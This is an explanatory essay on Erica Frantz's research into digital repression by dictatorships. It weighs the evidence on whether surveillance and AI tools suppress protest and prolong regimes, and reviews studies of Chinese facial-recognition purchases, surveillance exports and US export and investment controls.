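# Erica Frantz on autocracy and what her work implies for AI governance

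## What Frantz and her co-authors argued and what they asked governments to do

Erica Frantz is a political scientist at Michigan State University who studies how dictatorships keep and lose power and how democracies slide towards dictatorship. Campus Compact, an association of American colleges, credits her with eight books, including *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024). She wrote it with Andrea Kendall-Taylor, who directs the transatlantic security programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and Joseph Wright, a political scientist at Pennsylvania State University. The same three wrote the 2020 work on digital technology and dictatorship that brought her research into debates about artificial intelligence (AI).

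With Wright and Barbara Geddes, Frantz also built the Autocratic Regimes data set, which records when each authoritarian regime since 1946 began and when and how it ended. An autocracy, or dictatorship (Frantz uses the terms interchangeably), is a regime in which citizens cannot remove their leaders through free and fair elections. The data set counts regimes rather than leaders, so Egypt from 1952 to 2011 is one case even though several presidents ruled in that time.

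In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) define digital repression as the use of new technologies, chiefly the internet, social media and AI, to repress citizens and keep political control. The definition covers a government that switches off the mobile network for an afternoon as well as one that searches bank records for future dissidents. They add that democracies do some of this too, though less on average.

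### From street protest to longer-lasting dictatorship

That working paper contains the statistical tests. *The Digital Dictators*, a 2020 essay in Foreign Affairs, brought the argument to a wider public. It begins by recalling that many analysts around 2000 wrongly expected the internet and mobile phones to weaken dictators by letting citizens easily find information and one another. Events supported this expectation for a while, as social media helped protesters bring down four of the world's longest-ruling dictators, in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen.

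Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright do not dispute that part. They argue that it changed what dictators have to fear. For most of the twentieth century the main danger was a coup, and rulers guarded against it by overpaying the security services or by rotating powerful people through posts so that nobody built up a following. These measures do little to stop mass protests. By the co-authors' count, protests brought down 23 percent of the regimes that fell between 2001 and 2017, and coups about nine percent. Elections removed more regimes than protests did, but many of those elections followed mass protest campaigns, so the three still rank protest as the greatest threat.

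Protest depends on coordination, which a regime can disrupt before any crowd forms. It can block the channels people use, flood them with other messages, arrest the organisers, or persuade everyone else that the police are reading what they write. Frantz and her co-authors use Cambodia as their main example. Before the election of July 2013, the traditional media gave the opposition little coverage, so it campaigned online. The election was fraudulent, and thousands of people took to the streets. Hun Sen's government responded with both force and digital measures. An internet provider temporarily blocked Facebook in August, and in December the authorities in Siem Reap province closed more than 40 internet cafés. In 2014 the government announced a "Cyber War Team" to monitor hostile activity online, and a year later it passed a law that gave it broad control over telecommunications firms.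 Anti-government protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017.

The case is only suggestive, because the same protesters faced police violence throughout and the co-authors credit the digital measures with only part of the effect. None of these measures, as they describe them, required AI.

The three argue that regimes that step up digital repression also tend to step up torture and killing, because surveillance lets them identify whom to seize. In Egypt, for example, the government of Abdel Fattah el-Sisi put software on dissidents' phones that exposed their files, emails, contacts and movements, and reports linked at least 33 arrests of opposition figures to these attacks. Violence aimed at a few known people also provokes less anger than violence against a whole district, so it does the regime less political damage. This argument seems to conflict with a claim near the start of the essay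 that citizens who assume they are being watched change their behaviour, so the regime doesn't need physical force. Both may be true, the first of the few who carry on regardless and the second of the cautious majority, but the co-authors do not say so.

Frantz and her co-authors next link digital repression to how long dictatorships survive. The typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and nearly 25 since then. The regimes that avoided collapse after 2000 had used more digital repression than those that fell. In *Foreign Affairs* the three present this as a finding that digital autocracies have become far more durable, but in the working paper they call the results on survival mixed.

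Finally, they extend the argument beyond dictatorships. Much of the equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both ordinary and repressive purposes. A weak democracy may buy cameras to fight crime and later use them against the opposition, with few courts or watchdogs to stop it. The co-authors write that, in their own research, digital tools are associated with a higher risk of democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions, in countries where democracy is already fragile.

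### Why a regime no longer needs a Stasi

In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, Frantz and her co-authors use a comparison with the Stasi, East Germany's state security service, to argue that technology has changed repression and not merely added to it. They write that by 1989 the Stasi had almost 100,000 regular employees and between 500,000 and two million informants in a country of about 16 million people. It tapped telephones, opened letters at post offices, infiltrated underground groups and reported on family relationships. The co-authors also cite a ratio of one spy for every 66 citizens, or roughly 240,000 spies, which is presumably based on a narrower count of informants.

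Few dictatorships have come close to this. North Korea has one security officer or informant for every 40 citizens, but Iraq under Saddam Hussein had one for every 5,090 and Chad under Hissène Habré one for every 10,000. Money is part of the reason, but a regime that wants a force like the Stasi also has to recruit, train and equip thousands of people and keep them loyal, which takes years.

Software replaces most of the people a government would otherwise pay to watch its citizens. An officer can open only so many letters in a day, whereas a program that scans messages, posts and locations can cover far more people. It is also less intrusive than an officer watching in person, so citizens have less to resent. Governments save much less on punishment, because people still have to make arrests and staff prisons. In Xinjiang, the region where by the co-authors' account China has detained more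 than a million Uyghurs, the camps need guards even though facial recognition determines who may pass through neighbourhood gates.

Frantz and her colleagues write that a regime can buy surveillance technology, train a small group of officials to run it, often with help from China, and begin. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, had by then supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes. According to reports in 2019, Uganda's government used it to break into opponents' social media accounts and communications. Frantz and her colleagues also name sellers in democracies: Israeli and Italian firms that sold surveillance software to Uganda, and American firms that exported facial recognition to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Three years later, in a chapter of Ogden and Hagen's *Digital Repression* (2023), a collection from the journal Global Policy,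 Frantz and Kendall-Taylor concluded that an effective apparatus of repression is no longer limited to a handful of competent dictatorships. Because regimes can buy what they need, much of their advice concerns sellers.

### Seven uses of digital tools, and the part AI plays in each

In the working paper, the three co-authors distinguish seven ways digital tools help a regime survive. They treat AI as one ingredient among several, and its share varies a good deal between uses.

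Identifying opponents is the task that depends most on AI, because human clerks probably could not do it for a whole population. The Chinese Communist Party gathers tax returns, bank statements, and criminal and medical records. Frantz and her colleagues write that it then uses AI to pick out likely dissenters, much as doctors hope to find disease in people who still feel well. The police can then detain someone who has not yet organised anything.

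AI helps governments censor, but they can do it without AI. China's "Great Firewall" is the largest censorship system in the world. Government monitors and technology companies filter what people can read, and AI speeds the work by sorting text and images in bulk. If the filter fails, a government needs only control of the network to cut the connection altogether, as Iran's did nationwide during the protests of November 2019.

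Dictators also have trouble finding out what people think, because frightened people keep quiet. Gauging public opinion online partly solves this problem. Chinese authorities use digital tools to anticipate events that could become a focus for unrest, and then act before it spreads. In 2020, AI's contribution here was still mostly potential. The co-authors concede that regimes might not be able to use all the data they collected, but expect better analysis to fix this.

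Regimes use similar material to monitor their own insiders. On Weibo, the Chinese counterpart of Twitter, censors often leave up complaints about local corruption because the leadership can learn from them which officials are failing. This example does not involve AI.

Russia is the model for manipulating information. The Kremlin floods the internet with favourable stories and with competing accounts of embarrassing events. Automated accounts can spread this material without AI. The co-authors expected AI to matter more as microtargeting and deepfakes matured. Microtargeting fits a message to a particular person's weaknesses, while deepfakes are forged recordings or images that could discredit an opposition leader.

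Autocracies can also tie benefits to compliance. In China's "smart cities", government agencies share their records, and officials can grant or refuse individuals bus passes, passports, jobs and school places. Someone who criticises the party online may lose the right to rent a flat without a deposit. Linked databases would be enough to do most of this without AI. In *Foreign Affairs*, the co-authors write that the regime uses AI to compile "social credit scores", a claim they do not make in the working paper.

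Finally, a regime can imitate participation with only a website, and it does not have to change any policy as a result. Some local officials in China run online polls and consultation portals, and the political scientist Rory Truex found that such portals improved the party's image among less educated citizens.

On this reading, AI is essential to one of the seven uses, helps or could help with four, and is irrelevant to two. Most of the AI involved is software that recognises and sorts things (faces, posts, patterns in records), with deepfakes as the exception. A government that restricted only AI would leave a large part of this toolkit in place.

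### The advice to governments

The recommendations at the end of the essay address the United States almost exclusively. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright ask for the following:

- Export limits. Congress should restrict sales abroad of hardware with built-in AI for biometric identification, meaning the recognition of people by face, voice or gait.
- Sanctions on suppliers and officials. The United States should penalise more of the businesses that equip abusive authoritarian regimes for surveillance or train their officials in it. It should also use the Global Magnitsky Act, under which the Treasury can sanction foreign individuals, against those who commit or assist abuses that rely on AI. The co-authors name Chinese officials responsible for Xinjiang as clear candidates.
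- Investment limits. Congress should consider a law to stop American money going to companies that build AI tools for repression, such as the Chinese firm SenseTime.
- Safeguards in fragile democracies. US agencies and civil society groups should help these countries to strengthen the laws that govern surveillance, and help local watchdogs to check abuse.
- A shared democratic standard for digital surveillance. Like-minded democracies should agree on a balance between security on one side and privacy and human rights on the other, and enforce common rules, partly through the United Nations and similar bodies.
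- American leadership in AI. The United States should stay ahead in the technology and shape global norms for its use, beginning with good practice at home that others would want to copy. The three call this perhaps the most critical item.

The proposed limits on exports and investment and the sanctions on suppliers come from *The American AI Century*, a December 2019 report by Kendall-Taylor's think tank, CNAS, which the essay credits for them. The report also contains the Magnitsky proposal and the call to set norms with allies, so the essay draws on it somewhat more than it acknowledges. The report is also more specific about how to carry out the proposals. For exports, it wanted Congress to update an existing statute that restricts sales of crime-control equipment to China, whereas the essay names no destination. For sanctions, it pointed to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's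 register of restricted foreign organisations, to which the Trump administration had added eight Chinese technology companies in October 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang.

The last recommendation reflects its origin in a CNAS plan for keeping America's lead in AI, which had chapters on research budgets, visas and semiconductor supply. The co-authors' research on dictatorships gives direct reasons to worry about who sells surveillance tools and about weak courts in the countries that buy them, but no comparable reason to think that an American lead in AI would make a dictatorship less repressive. Any such effect would come through norms, and would depend on the leading country behaving well and others choosing to imitate it.

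The US government was already moving in the same direction on exports. In July 2020, the Commerce Department was considering whether to extend its export controls, which then covered fingerprint and voiceprint technology, to other biometric systems, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2020).

Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's 2023 chapter for Ogden and Hagen, written without Wright, contains one paragraph of advice. Because regime type is among the strongest predictors of how much digital repression a government uses, they start with the parts of democracy that restrain governments: the legal system, the courts, and civil society organisations that can expose abuse. They still want updated legislation so that democratic countries do not enable repression abroad, and they now ask this of America's allies as well. They leave out sanctions, SenseTime, the surveillance standard and the race for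 leadership in AI, which were all in the 2020 list. They also acknowledge, as that list did not, that researchers do not yet know which laws would effectively limit abuse in a new or fragile democracy that buys these tools for legitimate reasons.

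## What country data show about digital repression and regime survival

Limits on the sale of surveillance technology matter most if the technology helps dictators stay in power. In a March 2020 working paper, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright tested whether it does, using data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that asks about 2,500 country experts to rate political conditions around the world. They found that digital repression is associated with fewer protests and more state violence, but they did not establish that it makes a dictatorship last longer.

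### How the co-authors measured digital repression

Few governments disclose how much they censor or watch, so Frantz and colleagues relied on expert ratings. Their index combines the answers to six questions about each country in each year:

- how far the government deletes or filters political posts on social media
- how thoroughly it monitors political content there
- how often it shuts down social media
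- how often it shuts down the internet
- how often it blocks websites to censor political information
- how widely people use social media that the government or its agents control

The average dictatorship scores 0.79 on this index and the average democracy −0.51. The co-authors report their results for a one-unit rise, which is about three-quarters of the gap between those averages.

A separate index measures digital capacity, meaning a state's technical ability to filter, shut down or regulate online activity, whether or not it does so. The co-authors adjust for capacity because a state needs some technical ability to repress online, and because that ability may be associated with longer regime survival. Some states, such as Eritrea and Tajikistan, repress more than their capacity would suggest, since switching off a network takes little skill.

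The tests cover dictatorships from 2001 to 2017 and pair each year's events with the previous year's rating. Without this lag, the tests could confuse cause and effect. Tunisia's ratings for 2011, for example, fell sharply because protesters removed the dictator, Ben Ali, that year, but the low ratings could be mistaken for the reason for the protests.

The six answers are highly consistent with one another (reliability 0.94 out of 1) but agree poorly with outside measures. The index correlates at only 0.20 and 0.25 with two independent counts of internet shutdowns, and at 0.17 with a separate rating of political filtering. This may not be the experts' fault, because the two shutdown counts also correlate weakly with each other (0.24). The co-authors suggest that the counts include local shutdowns, such as those in Kashmir, while V-Dem's experts think mainly of the capital and other large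 cities. Alternatively, the experts may form a general impression of how harsh a government is and let it influence all six answers.

### How dictatorships fall

Of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, coups removed about a third and protests 16 percent. That pattern reversed between 2001 and 2017, when protests accounted for 23 percent of regime collapses and coups for nine percent.

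These percentages are based on small numbers. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, subtitled *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, 44 regimes fell between 2000 and 2017, ten of them to protests and 19 through elections. In the working paper, the co-authors call protests and elections "tied" as the most common way for a dictatorship to end, which does not fit those figures. Their ranking of protest as the main threat therefore depends on how many of the elections followed protest campaigns. They name three that did, in Guinea, Mali and Egypt, but give no total.

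The counts also suggest that protests became the leading danger to dictatorships largely because coups became rarer. Protests brought down a dictatorship about once every two years both before and after 2000, while the rate for coups fell from more than one a year to about one every four years. These rates are rough because the number of dictatorships also changed over this time.

### Fewer protests and more violence

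To study protest, the co-authors mainly compare each regime with itself as its level of digital repression changes, so lasting differences between countries such as China and Togo cannot produce the result. The protest data come from the Mass Mobilization Project, which records anti-government protests of at least 50 people. Dictatorships faced at least one such protest in 58 percent of the years in the sample. A one-unit rise in digital repression is associated with a 4 to 6 percentage point lower chance of protest the following year, so a typical regime's chance would drop from 58 percent to about 53. It is also associated with roughly 6 to 10 percent less protest on a measure that counts events.

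The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The estimate is negative under every method the co-authors try, though in some versions it is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When they add 20 other variables one at a time, the result in their stricter model loses significance only with trade or judicial independence. The 4 to 6 point figure comes from a flexible machine-learning method. Simpler linear models give much larger drops, and in the appendix the co-authors suggest the true effect could be between 10 and 30 points.

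Myanmar has since become an exception to this average pattern. According to Fulcrum's *When Digital Repression Backfires*, the army repeatedly cut internet access after its coup in February 2021, which increased hostility to the junta and pushed its opponents towards encrypted apps and Starlink, the satellite internet service. Four years into the civil war, the army still had not regained control.

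The next test concerns high-intensity repression, meaning open state violence such as torture and political killing. Digital tools might increase this violence by helping the police find their targets, as Frantz and her co-authors argue, or reduce it by helping the regime stop protests before there are crowds to attack. They compared one-year changes in digital repression with one-year changes in V-Dem's rating of torture and political killing, and found that the two rise together. Increases in digital repression also preceded increases in violence, but the reverse was not reliably true.

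Both ratings come from V-Dem's experts, who could raise the two together if they had a general impression that a government had become harsher. The co-authors partly address this problem by repeating the test with scales drawn from US State Department and Amnesty International reports. The relationship remains positive, but its size varies widely. They also get a positive result with a measure by the political scientist Christopher Fariss, but its yearly changes hardly correlate with V-Dem's (0.05), which is a problem because the test relies on yearly changes. A government that feels newly threatened may also order more surveillance and more arrests at once, in which case neither causes the other. Still, the evidence counts against the hope that digital control will replace older, more violent forms of control.

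### Whether digitally repressive regimes last longer

Regime collapse is harder to study than protest because it is much rarer. The co-authors mention 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017, but their models could use only 35, spread over 929 regime-years (a regime-year is one regime observed for one year). The yearly risk of collapse in this sample was therefore about 3.8 percent.

They first compare different regimes with one another. A regime that scores one unit higher on digital repression has a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, which is a third of the total risk. If the risk stayed constant from year to year, about 32 percent of regimes would fall within ten years at a yearly risk of 3.8 percent, compared with about 22 percent at 2.5 percent.

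Digital repression may not be the cause of this difference, because regimes that censor heavily also differ from others in many other ways. When the co-authors follow each regime over time, the estimated effect is close to zero and not statistically significant. If that result is right, a government that adds digital repression does not change its prospects and still faces the 32 percent risk.

However, the within-regime test is weak because most regimes' scores hardly change, and change within regimes accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the index. The margin of error runs from a reduction in yearly risk of roughly 1.2 points to an increase of 0.4, so the test could have missed a real benefit.

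The between-regime result is also fragile. It appears under the co-authors' preferred method but loses significance when they use standard alternatives. An appendix table marks the preferred method's estimate as significant, but the accompanying text calls it insignificant. The co-authors conclude in the appendix that the results offer "little support" for the idea that digital repression stabilises autocracies.

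They add that doubling the sample would roughly halve the standard error, the usual measure of a result's imprecision, and so make one of the weaker estimates significant. But standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes about four times as much data. With 35 collapses in 17 years, that would mean waiting for more than a hundred more collapses.

Digital capacity predicts survival better than digital repression does. In the co-authors' preferred models, higher capacity is associated with a lower risk of collapse, both between regimes and within the same regime over time. The capacity index covers skilled staff and resources, so it may simply identify competent states, which have many ways to stay in power. Having a supporting political party is associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 3.5 percentage points lower, a larger difference than that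 associated with one unit of digital repression.

Digital repression reduces protest, the main threat to dictators, but a rough calculation shows why it has no clear effect on their survival. Protests caused 23 percent of collapses, or about 0.9 points of the 3.8 percent yearly risk. A fall in the chance of protest from 58 to 53 percent is a reduction of about nine percent. If the protests that topple regimes fell by the same proportion, the yearly risk of collapse would drop by less than 0.1 points. The true figure could be higher, since digital repression may work better against large movements than small ones, or prevent some electoral defeats as well. But a drop of less than 0.1 points would be undetectable in a sample of 35 collapses, and it is far smaller than the 1.3 points in the between-regime comparison. Either digital repression protects dictators in ways other than preventing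 protest, or much of that 1.3 points reflects something else about the regimes that use it.

### How mixed results became "far more durable"

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues include none of this caution in the *Foreign Affairs* essay, which calls digital autocracies "far more durable". Three years later, in their chapter for Ogden and Hagen, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor wrote that digital repression "is making authoritarian regimes more durable". They cited the 2020 working paper, although its abstract describes the durability finding as small and statistically insignificant.

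In both places the writers support the claim by comparing the average scores of the 37 regimes that collapsed and the 54 that survived. In the working paper this comparison is only the starting point, and the co-authors note that other differences between regimes could explain the gap. There are also exceptions in both directions. Tunisia's old regime had the third-highest average score in the sample, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, but fell to protesters in 2011. Botswana, Mozambique, Tanzania and Singapore, all of which the data set classes as autocracies, had low scores, yet each had kept the same regime since the 1960s or 1970s.

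The essay also relies on the rise in the typical dictatorship's tenure from about ten years to nearly 25, but technology can't account for all of it. A regime that was 25 years old in 2017 came to power in 1992, so it had survived eight years before the digital period began. Many of the dictatorships that remained in 2000 were already old, and the more fragile ones had fallen. The age of the survivors would therefore have risen for a while even without social media.

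Coups also became much rarer over the same period, as the co-authors' figures show. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor had argued, in work that the 2020 paper cites, that dictators after the Cold War learned to use elections and other democratic institutions to prolong their rule. This could have lengthened the life of dictatorships with or without digital tools. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to compare similar regimes that adopted the tools at different times or to different degrees. The co-authors come closest to this with their within-regime test, which found no clear effect.

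### What the index leaves out

The country data can't support a claim about AI, because no item in the index measures it. A government that employs thousands of censors could score as high as one that uses software. The index doesn't cover facial recognition, street cameras or the analysis of tax and medical records, the tools that make China's case so striking. It also omits propaganda by automated accounts. Russia, the co-authors' leading example of online manipulation, has only a middling score.

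The data also stop in 2017, before the spread of chatbots and other generative AI. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace covers 2005 to 2024 in *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (2025), which draws on the same expert survey. He uses eight items on repression where Frantz and her co-authors used six. He drops state-controlled social media and adds arrests for online political content, false information spread by governments, and false information spread by parties. His capacity index has the same four items as theirs.

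Researchers could use these data for a new test of regime survival if they matched them with a record of the regimes that have fallen since 2017. The test would probably not settle whether digital repression helps regimes survive. The underlying survey goes back to 2000, so the test could cover about 24 years instead of 17. At the earlier rate of about two collapses a year, researchers would have around 50 cases, far too few for a much more precise answer. Feldstein's items also don't measure AI separately.

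### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides a more direct test of AI within a single country, studying what happened when Chinese police forces bought facial-recognition systems. The researchers collected nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified about 28,000 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. They matched these to 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a global news database. The reports cover protests, public demands and political threats, and each is assigned to a prefecture, the level of government below the province.

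The economists' first finding is that unrest leads the police to buy more surveillance technology. When unrest in a prefecture rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases of facial recognition rise by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases of high-resolution cameras also rise.

This makes the effect of the technology hard to measure. Police buy more facial recognition where there is unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people turn out to protest but is outside police control. They used an algorithm to find the combinations of conditions, such as thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere in China, that best predicted local unrest. They then tested whether the same protest-favouring weather produced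 less unrest in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where the police had also bought cameras, a similar increase in the combined stock reduced it by about half. Cameras without the software had no such effect, which suggests that the recognition software matters, not just the sight of cameras.

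The main weakness is that AI purchases, unlike the weather, are not close to random. Prefectures that buy more AI may be better governed, or may also repress unrest in other ways. The economists found that AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, so a general interest in new technology does not explain the result. Past unrest and local leaders' chances of promotion do not explain it either. These checks make the finding more credible, though they can't rule out every difference between police forces that buy early and those that don't.

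Censorship could also distort the news reports. Beraja and his co-authors reply that the authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, even though these differ in political sensitivity.

The study provides better evidence than the country data that AI can suppress unrest. It does not show that AI keeps regimes in power, because China had the same regime throughout and most of the events were far too small to challenge the party's rule. The economists warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

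They also found evidence that software replaces people. Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This supports the co-authors' comparison with the Stasi, but the evidence comes from a state that already had a large police force. A poorer government that buys the same system may lack the desk officers to use it.

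The police contracts also benefited the firms. Those that won one after a period of high unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly 49 percent. Some of these products were for the government, and others were for shops and other commercial customers. Firms without such contracts had no detectable losses. The winners also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so one government's effort to control its own citizens helped create products for sale abroad.

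## Evidence on surveillance exports, China's role and rules in democracies

The Chinese firms that won police contracts after unrest became more likely to export, and much of the advice from Frantz and her co-authors concerns surveillance exports. They argue that a regime can import the capacity to repress, and in 2020 they cited Chinese, Israeli, Italian and American sales as examples. Researchers have since collected records of the trade, making it possible to check who buys the technology, from whom and why.

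### Who sells surveillance AI, and to whom

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, compiled 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which a company in one country sold surveillance AI, chiefly facial recognition, to a buyer in another. They started from the sources behind a 2019 Carnegie report by Feldstein, then searched the websites and press coverage of the firms it named and of nearly 2,900 others. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, about 15 percent of the total, ahead of the United States with 215.

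Raw totals mostly reflect rich countries buying more of everything. The economists therefore looked at whether each pair of countries traded surveillance AI at all, and compared this with trade in other advanced goods, such as robots. After adjusting for income and distance, they found that China's lead over other exporters was 47 percentage points larger in surveillance AI than in the other goods.

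China's sales also leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies, which the economists treat as one group. Relative to its trade in other advanced goods, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a country in this group than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no such tilt. Self-restraint by American companies does not seem to explain the difference. Only three of the 23 companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced limits on such sales, and China's tilt was already visible, though smaller, before the first announcement in 2018.

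The simple averages are less dramatic. Among the 100 largest economies, autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5 deals each, including 2.2 with Chinese firms and 0.8 with American ones. Mature democracies averaged 18.2, including 1.6 with Chinese firms. So even in the countries that worry Frantz and her co-authors most, roughly three-quarters of the deals were with suppliers outside China.

The timing of purchases is better evidence of motive. When unrest rose by one standard deviation in an autocracy or weak democracy, the country's chance of importing surveillance AI from China that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The lowest of these estimates narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues found no such rise in mature democracies, in imports of American surveillance AI or in imports of other advanced goods from China. However, their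 measure of unrest is broad. It comes from a database of news reports and counts investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

### Crime as a reason to buy

Many buyers cite crime as their reason for importing surveillance technology. In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens found Chinese policing platforms in at least 80 countries. These platforms link cameras, criminal records and recognition software to a command centre. Countries with high crime were more likely to adopt one, as were countries of strategic importance to China. The level of democracy made little difference. Democracies such as France and Germany had these projects, as did autocracies such as Laos and Saudi Arabia.

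Greitens's findings and those of Beraja and colleagues can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two studies measure different things. Greitens recorded which countries had a Chinese platform. Beraja and colleagues tested whether China's surveillance sales leaned further towards undemocratic countries than its other sales did. The findings are easier to reconcile because the simple averages for Chinese deals (2.2 and 1.6) are fairly close.

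Greitens describes a Philippine project in which the buyer's wishes and China's coincided. During Xi Jinping's state visit in November 2018, the two governments agreed on a system of 12,000 cameras meant to cut crime by 15 percent. A Chinese state bank was to lend about 94 percent of the nearly $400 million cost. Philippine legislators objected that Huawei might have to pass data to the Chinese government, and the interior secretary replied that Filipinos would manage all of it.

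High crime is more useful for explaining why countries buy surveillance equipment than for predicting how they will use it, so Greitens's finding does not remove the co-authors' worry about dual-use equipment in weak democracies.

### What happens after the sale

Trade data can show that a country bought a system, but not whether officials installed it, learned to use it or aimed it at opponents. The economists' records also depend on public announcements, which are common for cameras but not for spyware (software that secretly extracts data from a phone or computer). Marcus Michaelsen, a contributor to Ogden and Hagen's collection, calls the spyware market "thriving, but obscure".

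Beraja and colleagues found that, among autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections. Imports of American surveillance AI were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less precise. Purchases of Chinese weapons also rose with unrest. They conclude that the imports and the decline may both result from a decision to tighten political control.

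They also give figures on regime change, which bear on the claim that digital tools make dictatorships last. One of the 21 countries that imported an above-median amount during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With so few cases, a gap at least this wide would appear almost one time in five even if the imports made no difference.

Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), come closer to testing cause and effect. They studied 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimated how much digital repression each recipient would have experienced without the projects, based on trends in countries that had none. In autocracies, Huawei's equipment increased surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and the punishment of people for what they posted online. They found none of these effects in democracies.

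They attribute the difference to motives and constraints. Autocrats have more reason to fear collective action, while democracies are more likely to have privacy laws, independent courts and civil society groups that resist misuse. The result supports the co-authors' view that a regime can import repressive capacity, at least if it already wants to repress.

A government may order Huawei equipment as part of a crackdown it has already planned, in which case repression might have risen with another supplier's equipment too. The study also does not isolate AI, because the projects cover telecommunications networks in general. Carter and Carter describe one component, a device that inspects internet traffic and can block it. Researchers have found Huawei's version in 72 countries and evidence of its use for censorship in at least 18.

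### Feldstein's objection

In *Understanding the Incentives Driving Digital Repression*, Feldstein (2023) argues that policymakers have misread the causes of digital repression and that China is not the main driver. He accepts that China subsidises technology exports, promotes its own technical standards and offers other governments a model to copy. But companies in Europe, Israel and the United States sell far more spyware than Chinese firms, and he sees little evidence that China exports repressive technology to spread its system of government. The officials he interviewed said the strongest reason to buy Chinese technology was its low price.

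Feldstein also thinks that analysts pay too much attention to the supply of technology. How a government uses it depends on the government's incentives, its security forces and what the public will tolerate. In Brazil, which has a tradition of protecting free expression, blocking websites would have provoked a backlash, so politicians including Jair Bolsonaro turned to disinformation. In an interview with the United States Institute of Peace, Feldstein gave the Philippines as another example. The press focused on Chinese cameras in Manila, but Rodrigo Duterte's government relied mainly on disinformation and harassment, and its main channel was Facebook, an American platform.

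He therefore thinks export controls can achieve little by themselves. Once companies are selling a general-use technology, governments can hardly stop it from spreading. A state that can't buy a finished surveillance system can assemble one from cameras, phones and software sold everywhere.

The trade figures support much of this. Most of the deals that Beraja and colleagues recorded did not involve China, and Carter and Carter found that market size, demand for cheap telecommunications and earlier Chinese aid, but not regime type, explained where Huawei's projects went. Feldstein's claim is less well supported if he means that China's motives are only commercial, because a Chinese firm may sell for profit while its government welcomes the political result. In testimony to a US commission on relations with China, Greitens (2025) described surveillance technology and police training as practical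 tools of a Chinese security policy that promotes the protection of regimes.

Feldstein also qualifies the claim that capacity can be imported. He told USIP that digital tools can transform repression in states with strong security services, such as China and Russia, but do less in Bangladesh or Uganda, which lack trained people to interpret and act on the information. The co-authors also use the example of Uganda, where the government reportedly used Huawei's help to break into opponents' accounts. This shows that a weak state can target a few people, which is far short of watching a whole population.

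### Where narrow controls could work

Feldstein's argument is strongest against controls on general-use technology, and the co-authors asked for something narrower. Spyware is the best candidate for narrower controls. It has far fewer harmless uses than a camera, and according to Feldstein, firms in democracies dominate the market, which gives their governments leverage. Suppliers must keep finding new flaws as phone makers fix old ones, so a government that loses its supplier will soon lose much of its ability to hack phones.

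Facial recognition is harder to control. American firms made less than a tenth of the deals with autocracies and weak democracies in the economists' data, so an American ban would leave most of the supply in place. Joint action could cover more of it, since Germany was the second-largest exporter of "smart city" systems, with 124 deals to China's 158. But Chinese firms could take over the lost sales, helped by their low prices.

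Beraja and colleagues nonetheless favour regulating this trade. They suggest borrowing from rules on goods that harm third parties, such as military dual-use technology or products made with child labour. In a newspaper commentary, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) noted that facial recognition can also benefit consumers and firms, so the rules need careful design.

A democracy may also decide that its companies should not equip abusive governments, even if another seller supplies them instead. This is a sound reason to control exports and investment, and it fits the co-authors' wish to keep American firms from enabling abuse. It does not imply that the controls will reduce repression in the buying country.

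### What governments have enacted

The United States has acted most visibly against individual companies. It has sanctioned Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii and several other Chinese makers of surveillance technology, as Carter and Carter note. Its main instrument, the Entity List, restricts what suppliers may send to a listed company. This can deprive a camera maker of American components, but it doesn't stop the company from selling cameras to Uganda. It also doesn't stop every shipment. A 2025 report by Democrats on the House committee on competition with China warned that American technology was still reaching China's surveillance system, according to Biometric Update's *Report finds US technology still flowing into China's surveillance system*.

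The Entity List has more effect on firms that depend on American suppliers or customers. The Commerce Department added the Israeli spyware company NSO Group in November 2021. In February 2024 it added Sandvine, a Canadian network company that Feldstein names as a supplier of censorship technology to Algeria and Uzbekistan. It removed Sandvine that October, after the firm committed to leaving dozens of undemocratic countries. The listing changed Sandvine's behaviour, but its former customers could look for another supplier.

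The United States has largely done what the co-authors asked on investment. In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from buying shares in SenseTime, the company named in their essay. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has prohibited American investment in Chinese firms developing AI intended for mass surveillance, among other uses. Congress wrote limits on outbound investment into law in December 2025.

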